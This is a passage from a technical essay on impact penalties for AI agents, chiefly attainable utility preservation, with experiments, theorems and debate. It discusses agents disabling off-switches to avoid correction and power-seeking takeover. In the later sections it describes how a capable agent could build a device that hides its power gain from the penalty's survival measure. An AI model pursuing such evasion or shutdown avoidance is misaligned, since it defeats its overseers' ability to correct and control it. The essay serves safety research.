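As an exception to the pattern in the table, a badly built penalty can push an agent with a correct reward towards harm, by penalising the good plan more than the bad one. Suppose the vase is cheap and the correct reward deducts only 0.25 for breaking it. Walking straight through then earns 0.75, the bucket plan 0.70 and the detour 0.80, so an agent following the reward alone would take the detour. But the detour has a penalty of 0.025 and the bucket plan has none, so above λ = 4 the agent puts out the bucket and breaks the vase. Some baselines create stronger incentives for harm than this.

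### Is the penalty just part of the reward?

A sceptic can reply that this distinction is only a matter of labelling. The agent maximises a single quantity, R − λP, and Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write AUP as one reward function of the state and the action. If the agent breaks the vase, that function scored breaking it above taking the detour, which is what it means for a reward to be misspecified. The split between the terms is also arbitrary, because designers could move half of λP into R without changing the agent's behaviour.

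Other work on alignment supports the sceptic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) define the objective in machine learning generally as the sum of a task term and λ times a regulariser, a term that steers training towards well-behaved solutions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) counts an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from people's true welfare, which covers both side effects and reward hacking.

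One can even derive something close to an impact penalty from uncertainty about the reward. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the agent knows only which true rewards are possible and how likely each is. At every step there is a probability p that a human tells it the true one. Until then, the agent does best by maximising:

```
average reward of the current state

  −  p/(1 − p)  ·  average over the possible true rewards of
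                   [ AU if it had done nothing all along  −  AU now ]
```

The fraction p/(1 − p) serves as the weight λ. If the agent expects to wait ten steps for the correction, p is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11. If it expects to wait two steps, p is 0.5 and the weight is 1. On this view, a penalty is what a sensible agent would subtract to account for the chance that its reward is wrong, and a faulty penalty is one more mistake about the reward.

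The formal point is correct, and no behaviour under a fixed R − λP could refute it. The derivation supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because the penalty it produces doesn't take the absolute value of changes in ability. Gains therefore offset losses, which gives the agent a reason to gain power. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might then prevent them from correcting it. The agent in the model can't do that, because the time of correction doesn't depend on its actions. AUP penalises gains partly to guard against an agent that avoids correction, and this precaution doesn't follow from the model.

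### What each diagnosis predicts

An agent's behaviour depends on the reward R and the penalty P together, but designers still need to know which of them failed. If they built R and P separately, they can change one and leave the other alone. When the agent breaks the vase, for example, they need to know whether the penalty's weight λ was too low or the penalty did not register the damage.

| Test | Complete penalty, λ too low | Penalty with a blind spot |
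|---|---|---|
| Raise λ | The agent takes the detour once λ passes 0.73 | The agent breaks the vase at every λ |
| Recompute the chosen plan's penalty with new auxiliary goals, one of which needs the original vase | High before and after | Jumps from zero |
| Correct the reward | The agent takes the detour | The agent takes the detour |

Someone who knows only that R − λP is misspecified can't predict the results of the first two tests. The third test can't separate the cases, although someone who sees the whole problem as a wrong reward would naturally try correcting the reward. That correction would save the vase but leave the blind spot in place for the next task.

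Recomputing the penalty with new goals is like testing a fitted model on new data. Turner and colleagues ran a similar experiment in two small gridworlds. They trained an AUP agent and an agent with no penalty, then graded both on true rewards that neither had seen. Each agent's score was the reward it collected in ten steps plus what it could still collect if it then learned the true reward. A test like this can expose a blind spot only if it includes a goal that depends on what the agent destroys.

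The distinction is therefore worth keeping because it helps locate the fault, even though it does not appear in the mathematics of the agent's choice. Penalty overfitting also differs from two other failures. In reward tampering, the agent corrupts the sensors or memory that produce its reward signal, whereas an agent that overfits a penalty leaves the measurement alone and gets a low reading by changing the world. In goal misgeneralisation, both R and P may be right, but the agent learns a goal that merely coincided with them during training. Maier and colleagues also treat this failure separately from misspecification.

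### Almost every proxy is hackable

If the penalty is formally part of the reward, theorems about proxy rewards apply to it. The broadest is by Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. They prove that if the agent can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

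The cleaning robot shows why randomising matters. The reward for the attic and the bedroom was safe when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. If the robot can also clean the attic with probability one half and otherwise do nothing, the stated reward gives this policy 0.5 and gives cleaning the kitchen for certain 0. The owner would get more from the clean kitchen, which is worth 1 to them, than from the randomised policy, which is worth 0.5.

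The general proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is found by multiplying each visit count by the corresponding reward and adding the results. If the available policies fill a region in the space of visit counts, a policy can be adjusted slightly in any direction, and if two rewards rank the policies differently, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because those policies still fill a region. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line.

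For R − λP, the theorem means that a penalty can make a wrong reward unhackable only by making the combined reward equivalent to the true one. A hard cap on expected penalty generally doesn't avoid this, because the policies under the cap usually still fill a region of policy space. But the result is too strict to tell a good penalty from a bad one. It counts a penalty as a failure if it ever ranks doing nothing above a harmless improvement, which AUP does by design. It also counts it as a failure when the proxy ignores good outcomes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters if its reward gives no credit for that. They add that an agent is far from guaranteed to hack a hackable reward.

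*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a threshold closer to the purpose of a penalty. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than some base policy. If the base policy is to do nothing, a penalty succeeds when the agent leaves things no worse than if it had done nothing. This is a much weaker requirement than agreement on every ranking, and the margin condition is one way to meet it.

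### The angle between proxy and true reward

Hackability concerns what could go wrong. To measure how often it does, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran 30,400 trials in gridworlds, cliff walks, trees and randomly generated environments. They picked a true reward, made increasingly different proxies for it, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the trials, the true reward rose and then fell.

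Their explanation is geometric. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, moving along it raises both rewards until the policy reaches a face. To raise the proxy further, the policy has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small.

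An impact penalty changes the angle between the optimised objective and the true reward. Suppose the true reward is progress on a task, minus damage inside the workshop, minus damage outside it, with equal weights, and that the three can vary independently. A reward for progress alone is about 55° away from the true reward. Adding a penalty with weight λ for damage inside the workshop only reduces the angle to a minimum of 35° at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 it is back to 51°. Penalising both kinds of damage would reduce the angle to zero at λ = 1. A penalty that misses some of the damage can therefore improve a reward considerably, but raising its weight eventually undoes the improvement.

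Karwowski and colleagues also derive two protections that both require an upper limit on the angle. One is to stop optimising as soon as some true reward within that limit might start to fall. In their experiments this prevented every drop but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the assumed limit is too small, the result can be as bad as having no protection.

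The other protection is a penalty on the part of a policy's visit counts at right angles to the proxy reward, with a weight proportional to the tangent of the assumed angle. The weight is nearly six times as large at 45° as at 10°, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. The penalty covers every direction that the proxy ignores, so it doesn't depend on a choice of auxiliary goals, but it also penalises harmless behaviour in those directions. Designers who use it need to know roughly how wrong the reward is, whereas those who use AUP need to know whether their auxiliary goals cover what matters.

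### Features that nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that leave out things people value, the kind of error impact penalties are meant to address. In its model, people want more of several features of the world, but resources are limited and the robot's reward includes only some of those features. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase a feature that earns reward.

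They also consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned feature constant, which amounts to a perfect impact penalty. With a suitable reward for the remaining features, any gain in reward is then a gain in true utility. They expect this to be hard to achieve robustly, since the set of unmentioned features is presumably large and unknown.

To illustrate a penalty that covers only some of the features, we can extend an example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* from two features to three. Let the true utility be x + y + z and the robot's reward be x alone. No feature can go below 0, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ to at most 30. Each feature starts at 3.

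| Features held fixed by the penalty | Final x | Final y | Final z | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 4.81 | 0 | 0 | 4.81 |
| y | 4.39 | 3 | 0 | 7.39 |
| y and z | 3.81 | 3 | 3 | 9.81 |

The partial penalty prevents more than half of the loss, but the robot still takes everything it can from z. Only the complete penalty leaves people better off than at the start.

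Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete reward eventually makes true utility as low as one likes. The condition, called compactness, says roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Neth objects that compactness is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem also needs some feature omitted from the reward to be able to fall far enough. In his two-feature example, which satisfies compactness, the limit on resources is 20 and x and y both start at 2. Maximising x drives y to zero, yet total utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because y cannot fall any further. Compactness is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value, and surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

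Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best achievable world always has at least one feature the proxy omits above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot lead to that world. "Actual Balance" requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and that losing it completely would leave the world worse than it is today, whatever else improved. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually does more harm than leaving things alone. Neth's results cover only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm arrives.

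Actual Balance can help designers judge how dangerous a blind spot is, if they count a feature as unmentioned only when neither the reward nor the penalty covers it. A blind spot does more damage when people have more to lose. In the three-feature example with y held fixed, the features start high, so the loss of z outweighs everything the robot can gain. If each feature had started at 2 instead, the robot would still drive z to zero, but total utility would rise from 6 to 6.64.

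Neth doubts that anyone could keep unmentioned features constant, since designers often use a proxy because those features are hard to measure. AUP partly avoids this problem by measuring abilities instead of features, but it can protect a feature only if at least one auxiliary goal depends on it.

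## What a small set of auxiliary goals can measure

The designers of an AUP agent choose a few auxiliary goals, but they want to protect everybody's interests, most of which they will never write down. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve the chosen goals protects an unlisted interest only if actions that damage that interest also tend to affect one of those goals.

### How many goals, and from what pool

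Suppose a plan destroys something that one goal in ten depends on, and the designers draw their auxiliary goals at random from all goals. The chance that none of five auxiliary goals depends on it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 30 auxiliary goals, the chance is about 4%.

Those chances apply to a single plan, fixed before the draw. If an agent compares a thousand such plans, each of which destroys a different thing, it will find on average 42 that none of the 30 goals registers. The designers need 66 goals to bring that average below one, or 132 if the agent compares a million plans. The number of goals needed grows with the number of plans compared, but slowly.

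Rare interests are harder to protect. If only one goal in a thousand depends on the thing destroyed, a random sample of 30 goals has a 97% chance of including none that do. An owner's attachment to one particular vase is probably rarer than that. If the pool has no goal that represents an interest, drawing more goals helps only when another goal depends on the same thing.

### Random goals in five gridworlds

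In their gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals without using information about what people want. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time, and these had only dozens of states. For each auxiliary goal, they gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. By default they used 30 such goals and λ = 0.67. The agent had at most 20 steps to complete a task worth 1 point. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers took 2 points off its grade, but the agent never saw the deduction.

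| Level | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary agent |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth | Ordinary agent |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch before a shutdown | Ordinary agent, one-step AUP, losses-only AUP, starting-state AUP, relative reachability |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Inaction AUP, relative reachability |
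| Interference | Blocking a pallet that was already on its way to a person | Starting-state AUP |

The full AUP agent, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, passed every level. Two of the failed variants differ from it only in their baseline. The losses-only variant disabled the off-switch, the behaviour that the absolute value is meant to prevent.

The one-step variant failed because its value for doing nothing is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch one step later. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250 and doing nothing has a value of 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent would lose about 250 if it were shut down. The full agent avoids this mistake by using inaction rollouts.

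Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If so, those two choices, rather than AUP's random goals, explain why AUP did better. Remarkably, the agent needed only five random goals. The researchers argued that if the AUs of different goals were unrelated, they would have had to draw an enormous number before one resembled "don't have side effects".

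However, the levels mostly test for ordinary accidents. The agent planned thoroughly, but each board was tiny and had only one side effect that counted, so few harmful plans could have avoided the penalty.

### One random goal in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in much larger worlds in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used SafeLife, an environment that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to grade agents on both reward and side effects. Its worlds follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A world can have billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, but not for leaving existing green patterns alone. Its side-effect score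 measures how far the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent.

The researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, to reduce what the agent saw to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. They used it instead of a separate random reward for each state because there were billions of states, and no agent could have learned its AU for such a goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of the auxiliary reward it could collect from different situations, then trained for another 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty.

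| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

The researchers tuned their settings only on the first task, so the other three are a fairer test. They also tried a much simpler penalty, based on how many cells differ from their starting state. In the three worlds where nothing changes unless the agent disturbs it, this penalty limited side effects at least as well as AUP, partly because it nearly matches the score the researchers used to grade side effects. But the agent received less reward than with AUP, and usually received none where yellow cells appeared at random.

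The choice of auxiliary goal mattered. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's number with a random weighted sum of the pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the world with yellow cells but hardly at all elsewhere. Using the task reward itself as the auxiliary goal gave no improvement over PPO. Longer training didn't generally weaken the penalty. In three further runs of 15 million steps, side effects fell by another 12–53% on three tasks and rose by 17% in the world with yellow cells. This is mildly reassuring about penalty overfitting, though there may be no worse behaviour for an agent to find by training longer on the same small task.

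If auxiliary goals act as a sample, using more of them should work better, and in the gridworlds it did. In SafeLife, four or eight goals did worse than one, which surprised the researchers. This is probably weak evidence about sampling, because the extra goals did not make the sample any larger. Turner and colleagues report that they left the settings they weren't varying at their defaults, so the autoencoder still produced a single number. By their description, each additional goal was that same number, at most multiplied by a constant, with its AUs learned separately. The researchers also tested autoencoders that produced up to 64 numbers, but only with one auxiliary goal at a time. Side effects usually increased, and the researchers found that these more complicated goals were harder to learn.

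### Why unrelated goals move together

Most goals share preconditions, such as the agent being switched on, being able to move and having materials to work with. An accident that removes one of these lowers many AUs at once, so measuring the AU of even an arbitrary goal can detect it. Turner and colleagues suspect this explains their SafeLife result, because destroying a pattern reduces what the agent could achieve for a wide range of goals.

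Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needed only one random auxiliary goal in SafeLife. Turner called this "crazy" and knew of no existing theory that explained it. His essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* suggests that big changes are hard to undo and so shift the attainable utility of nearly any goal. The agent is rewarded for the changes its task requires, so the penalty mainly discourages unnecessary ones. The essay contrasts this explanation with the idea that AUP works by preserving access to individual states, which would require a great many goals in a world with a billion states.

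He also gives a mathematical reason to expect random goals to track power. The penalty is the average absolute change in AU, whereas the change in power is the change in average AU. Rises and falls can cancel out in the change in power but not in the penalty, so with enough random goals the penalty is at least as large as the change in power over those goals.

Power in this sense can be a coarse measure. Suppose an agent can reach any of N states and stay there, and it hardly discounts the future. Its AU for a goal with random rewards then depends on the best state it can reach, whose reward averages N/(N + 1). If an accident puts half the states out of reach, the average drops to N/(N + 2), a relative loss of 1/(N + 2). That is 4.5% with 20 states, but only 0.1% with 1,000. Shutdown removes nearly all of the agent's AU in either case, so random goals of this kind are good for detecting it.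 But in a large world, the average AU for these goals barely changes when the agent loses half its options.

### Two goals and three features

A link between abilities that holds when side effects are accidental can fail when an agent has searched for its plan. Suppose people value the sum of three features of the world. The designers use two auxiliary goals, one that depends on the first feature and one on the second, and penalise the total absolute change in those two features.

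| Change in the three features | Harm to people | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1) | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 0, −3) | 3 | 0 |

Ordinary accidents tend to resemble the first row, because a fire or a flood damages many things together. Suppose each feature's loss in an accident has a part common to all three features and a separate part, and the common part has four times the variance. As long as every feature falls, the correlation between penalty and harm is then 0.98. Designers who had only seen accidents would think the penalty measured harm very well. But an agent that searches for plans with a high reward and a low penalty will prefer the second row if it gains anything from the third feature, whatever the value of λ.

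Adding more goals would shrink this gap but might not close it. With 1,000 features and 30 linear goals, the changes that incur no penalty still form a space of at least 970 dimensions. All of those changes are harmless only if the weights that people give to the features can be written as a combination of the weights in the auxiliary goals. In the three-feature example, a single goal would be enough if it were the sum of all three features, since the penalty would then equal the harm in both rows. But the designers would have to know what people value to choose that goal. Three goals with one feature each would also catch every harmful change, but they would give a penalty of 2 to a harmless exchange such as (+1, −1, 0).

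Real AUs aren't linear, and some of the differences make the penalty work better than this picture suggests. An AU depends on the means to a goal as well as on what the goal rewards. Suppose the third feature is the electricity supply, and the agent needs electricity to improve the first feature. Ruining the supply would then change the AU of the goal that depends on the first feature, so penalising changes in that AU protects both features. It may also be impossible to damage one feature without affecting anything else.

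Other differences make the penalty worse. An AU doesn't fall if the agent has a substitute for what it destroys, as with the bucket. In a note added in June 2021, Turner wrote that he still expected AUP to solve much of the side-effect problem for AI below human level, when one agent serves one person. But he expected trouble in tasks other than physically handling nearby objects. Damage on the other side of the world may not change the agent's auxiliary values at all.

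### When the true reward arrives later

A 2022 model by Turner and colleagues makes the sampling view exact. In the model, the agent doesn't know the true reward until a human reveals it. They compare the agent to a restaurant that has no customers yet and is best off preparing for a range of likely orders.

In this model the pool is the set of possible true rewards, weighted by how likely each is. Designers who knew the pool could use it directly, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it is also hard to specify. They regard existing penalties as ways of acting reasonably without knowing the pool, and they didn't show that AUP solves their model. They say that choosing a baseline and deciding how to treat gains are still "more of an art than a science".

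A test of AUP on rewards it had not seen used the Options and Damage levels and 20 random auxiliary goals. The table shows AUP's advantage over an agent with no penalty.

| True reward revealed after ten steps | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards: share on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random rewards: average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random rewards: median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
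| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of the previous reward | −2 | −20 |

The advantages of 472 and 495 are close to 500, the discounted sum of losing 2 points at every step forever. More surprisingly, AUP loses little in the last row, even though that reward gives the agent points for causing the side effect. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner once somebody wants it there, while an agent that has already pushed it there can't get it out.

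The researchers drew the random true rewards in the same way as the auxiliary goals, which is the most favourable case for treating the auxiliary goals as a sample of the true rewards. But AUP did no better than the rival method on a typical random reward in Damage, and the researchers were unsure why. It still protected the person almost perfectly, so its success on the goal people cared about didn't come from a general benefit to unseen goals.

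### Can a penalty do without human values?

Random goals appealed to AUP's supporters because they seemed to avoid the need to specify what people value. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, doubted that this would work outside gridworlds. She argued that in the real world, most differences between random goals would involve things like the positions of air molecules. A penalty based on such goals would mostly measure changes that nobody cares about.

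Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, claimed more broadly that it is hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Two of the three are easy to achieve together. For example, if the task reward can never exceed 1, a penalty of 2 for anything except doing nothing is perfectly safe and uses no information about values, but the agent never acts. Shah expected a similar trade-off in AUP, where an agent with λ low enough to carry out interesting plans would also carry out catastrophic ones. He said he hadn't proved this.

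Turner replied that the content of the goals matters less than his critics supposed, because the penalty measures what the agent can do rather than how the world has changed. An agent that takes over the world becomes better at nearly everything, including arranging air molecules, so a penalty based on even a silly goal would detect the takeover. He also thought it was too early to call the problem impossible, because researchers had recently overcome several difficulties with impact measures that had looked insoluble, and because people easily mistake not yet seeing a solution for proof that none exists.

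He added that AUP partly reflects human values without anyone specifying them. If people dislike what the agent is about to do, they are more likely to switch it off, and that prospect changes its AUs and raises the penalty. Shah welcomed this effect but pointed out that a penalty becomes less independent of values the more its safety depends on it. The effect also works only when people can respond.

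Turner's reply is convincing about large gains in power that the agent's own AUs reflect. It doesn't answer Krakovna's objection about smaller harms, since the change (0, 0, −3) involves no gain in power. Designers could add goals until every feature of the world affected at least one of them, but most of those features would matter to nobody. Useful plans would then have higher penalties too, and safety depends on the ratio of the penalties for harmful plans to those for useful ones. Designers can improve that ratio by choosing goals that reflect what people care about, but then the penalty is no longer independent of human values.

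Even drawing goals at random requires a choice of this kind. Repainting a vase can be penalised only if the agent's description of the world includes colour, because only then can a random goal reward green and blue vases differently. Krakovna concluded that the measure stays the same under finer descriptions only if it starts from the coarsest one that still captures everything the true reward depends on. Picking that description requires knowing roughly what people value. In SafeLife the autoencoder determined the description, with no guarantee that it would keep the right details.

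On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host, Daniel Filan, asked what, other than people caring about it, distinguishes steering a hurricane into an important city from other effects on the world. Krakovna said she largely agreed with Shah, and that it is "probably not possible to construct an impact measure that's value agnostic" and also useful. She had earlier suggested a more modest standard, under which a penalty is worthwhile if it is easier to design than a complete account of human values. For example, an agent might infer from a room full of intact vases that people have taken care not to break them. This standard seems right, because a penalty can depend on values and still be useful if it needs less information about them than a correct reward would.

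### Auxiliary goals in recent work

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 kept the form of the AUP penalty but changed its inputs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) estimates the values of states in several imagined situations and penalises the average decrease across them. Its penalty ignores increases, so it lacks AUP's protection against an agent that gains ability by avoiding shutdown.

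*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes an AUP penalty one of five objectives in a strict order of priority. The agent first satisfies the safety objectives, which include keeping its off-switch accessible and keeping the penalty low, and then pursues its task using only the actions that remain. The proofs hold for any set of auxiliary goals that is diverse enough. With a strict order, designers no longer have to choose λ, and no task reward can outweigh a penalty. But a harmful plan that incurs no penalty satisfies the penalty objective as well as doing nothing does, so another safety objective has to exclude it.

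*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three weaknesses of the original method. Designers have to compute optimal action values for every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper replaces the action values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and the guarantee doesn't limit how bad any one of them is.

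*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* differs most from the use of random goals. It first requires the agent to keep harm to the one being cared for at an acceptable level, and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. It contrasts this order with earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who learn a penalty for side effects from feedback but put the assigned task first and reduce side effects only within a set limit on lost task performance.

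## Gaining ability without moving the measured abilities

Turner argued that AUP could guard against catastrophes as well as small side effects such as broken vases, because a large gain in power should raise the AU of almost any goal. He then described how a very capable agent could take over without changing the AUs its designers measure.

### Why limiting power might be enough

Turner argues from the premises that agents cause catastrophes because they seek power and that the AUP penalty rises when an agent gains power. If both are true and λ is high enough, the penalty removes the agent's reason for causing a catastrophe, and designers don't have to tell the agent what people value.

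The premise about catastrophes is Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which he published in an essay as TurnTrout: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys somebody's ability to get what they want, so his criterion is lost attainable utility (AU) rather than deaths or damage.

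He supports the conjecture by claiming that people who control the future can still achieve much of what they value, and that an agent would realistically take that control away only to use it for a goal of its own.

Turner thinks people's ability to achieve their values is more robust than the values themselves. He accepts that human values are complicated, and that a mind lacking just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, might build a worthless future. But with energy, time and skill, people can recover from most losses, and a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from improving life in another. Human preferences seem to contain few conditions that a single event could violate for good. By contrast, an agent that valued only universes in which nobody had ever tied a shoe would lose everything once someone tied one.

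The claim about agents rests on competition for resources. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, with the same reward function, which rewards each for its own power. Most goals need resources, so Giant has to keep Ogre away from them, and Ogre could gain power by getting rid of Giant, even though neither is hostile to the other. An agent with a large goal that ignores people would come into conflict with them in the same way.

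### Catastrophes that need no power

Turner lists some exceptions himself. An agent rewarded for hurting people would cause a catastrophe for its own sake, and an AI that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war by accident. The conjecture also leaves out the combined effects of many agents. Turner claims only that power is the usual reason. (He later came to doubt that trained systems pursue their reward at all, which would make the best policy for a reward a poor guide to their behaviour.)

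Krakovna isn't convinced even of this. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all kill vast numbers of people without anybody taking over the world. In her example, an AI in a laboratory earns reward by designing new viruses, and one of them escapes and causes a pandemic. Even if the escape is an accident, it can result from the policy that earns the agent the most reward. If precautions take time that the agent could spend designing viruses, and it can carry on without the staff, its best policy is to skip the precautions, even though it gains no power by doing so.

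The conclusion also doesn't fully follow from the premises. Joe Collman objects that removing one cause of harm can leave others, and this applies to any agent with more than one harmful plan. The rewards in this table are invented.

| Plan | Reward | Gains power | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the world | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Skip precautions and let a virus escape | 20 | No | Yes |
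| Work carefully | 19 | No | No |

Without a penalty, the agent takes over the world. The conjecture is correct for this agent, since its best policy is catastrophic and power is the reason. With a heavy penalty on power, the agent lets the virus escape, because that earns 1 more than working carefully.

Turner later restated his argument as a contrapositive: if catastrophe implies power-seeking, then an agent that doesn't seek power doesn't cause a catastrophe. The logic is valid, but the premise has to hold for every plan that might be best under the penalty, and his examples concern only plans that are best without the penalty.

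A commenter on the essay objected that "catastrophe" lumps together outcomes that differ enormously. An asteroid strike would ruin nearly everyone's abilities, but it would also end torture, and an AI that wanted people to suffer could do far worse. If such an AI were about to escape, releasing a paperclip maximiser might be the best option left, even though it would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Turner replied that "catastrophe" is a useful word even though some catastrophes are worse than others, just as "good" is useful even though some good outcomes are better than others. That seems right, but a penalty on power alone gives an agent no reason to prefer the lesser catastrophe.

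### A machine that hides the gain

The penalty measures power only if at least one auxiliary goal tracks power. Turner considers a very simple one, survival, with a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. An agent that hoards resources, prevents its shutdown or takes over the world becomes better able to survive, so its survival AU rises and it incurs a penalty. Turner thinks this penalty covers all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios if the designers compare acting and then waiting a week with only waiting a week.

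He nevertheless expects a smart enough agent in a rich enough world to get round it. Agents seek power to achieve their own goals, and survival AU is only a proxy for their ability to do so. Suppose the agent builds a machine that watches its behaviour and, if the agent ever starts to maximise its survival, limits it to the survival AU it had before. The agent can then gather as much power as it likes without raising its survival AU.

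The survival AU stays where it was because it measures how long the agent could stay on if it tried, and the machine would interfere if it tried. In practice the machine never has to do anything, because the agent is pursuing something else. With some illustrative numbers:

| Goal | AU after doing nothing | AU after the plan | Change divided by the no-op AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival (auxiliary) | 90 | 90 | 0 |
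| The agent's task (primary) | 10 | 1,000 | 99 |

With survival as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty is |90 − 90| / 90 = 0, even though the agent's ability to do its task has grown a hundredfold. No value of λ discourages this gain. The margin κ is zero if the agent uses its new power to do serious harm.

The bucket in the vase example actually let the agent keep arranging flowers, whereas the machine exploits the "if it tried" condition on which every AU depends. Adding more auxiliary goals wouldn't reliably solve this because, as Turner acknowledged, a device could hold all their AUs constant at once.

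Shah still likes auxiliary AUs as a measure of power. He thinks they depart from the ordinary notion of power only in very weird circumstances or when an agent is searching for ways to game them. This is a good defence of the measure for weak agents, since no agent in the gridworlds or SafeLife could have built such a machine. It is weaker for the agents Turner had in mind, which he assumed could find optimal policies instantly.

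### Using the primary reward as the gauge

Turner's repair is to drop the separate auxiliary goal and measure the agent's ability to achieve its primary reward R:

```
P(s, a) = |Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, no-op)| / Q*(s, no-op),     with Q* now the action value for R
```

The same plan now has a penalty of λ(1,000 − 10) / 10 = 99λ. The agent can't get round the penalty as before, because the penalty now measures the very ability it would need to gain, which is the ability to achieve R. The designers also already have R, even if it is wrong, so they don't have to guess which auxiliary goals will track power.

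One objection is that the agent doesn't maximise R. It maximises R − λP, and perhaps it could become much better at that while its measured ability to achieve R stayed the same. Turner answers with an inequality. Penalties are never negative, so they can only lower the total that a policy collects:

```
total of (R − λP)  ≤  total of R          for every policy, because P ≥ 0

AU of (R − λP)     ≤  AU of R             in every state
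```

If designers keep the AU of R down, they therefore also limit the AU of the penalised reward, R − λP, but the limit can be loose. Suppose the agent could collect 1,000 of R but, because of penalties, at most 10 of R − λP. It could then increase its AU for R − λP a hundredfold without increasing its AU for R. Turner noted this and didn't think it mattered much. It would matter if the agent could make its later penalties disappear, for example by building a subagent.

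### Three further changes

Turner then changed the formula three more times. In the versions below, V*(s) is the AU of R in state s, and "V* after a" is the expected AU on the next step if the agent takes action a.

```
ignore immediate reward:      P = |V* after a − V* after no-op| / Q*(s, no-op)

rescale:                      P = |V* after a − V* after no-op| / (V*(s) − Q*(s, no-op))

charge only for increases:    P = max(V* after a − V* after no-op, 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s, no-op))
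```

**Ignoring immediate reward.** Q* includes the reward for the action itself, so the repaired penalty partly penalises the agent for doing its task. Suppose a sorting robot gets a reward of 5 for each parcel, and its future AU is 100 whether or not it sorts the next one, ignoring discounting. Sorting a parcel then has a penalty of 5/100, or 0.05, although the robot has gained no power. If the penalty compares only the AUs that follow each action, it falls to zero. Evan Hubinger pointed out that this change is safe only if it's safe for the agent to maximise R one step at a time, because the penalty no longer covers reward that the agent collects immediately.

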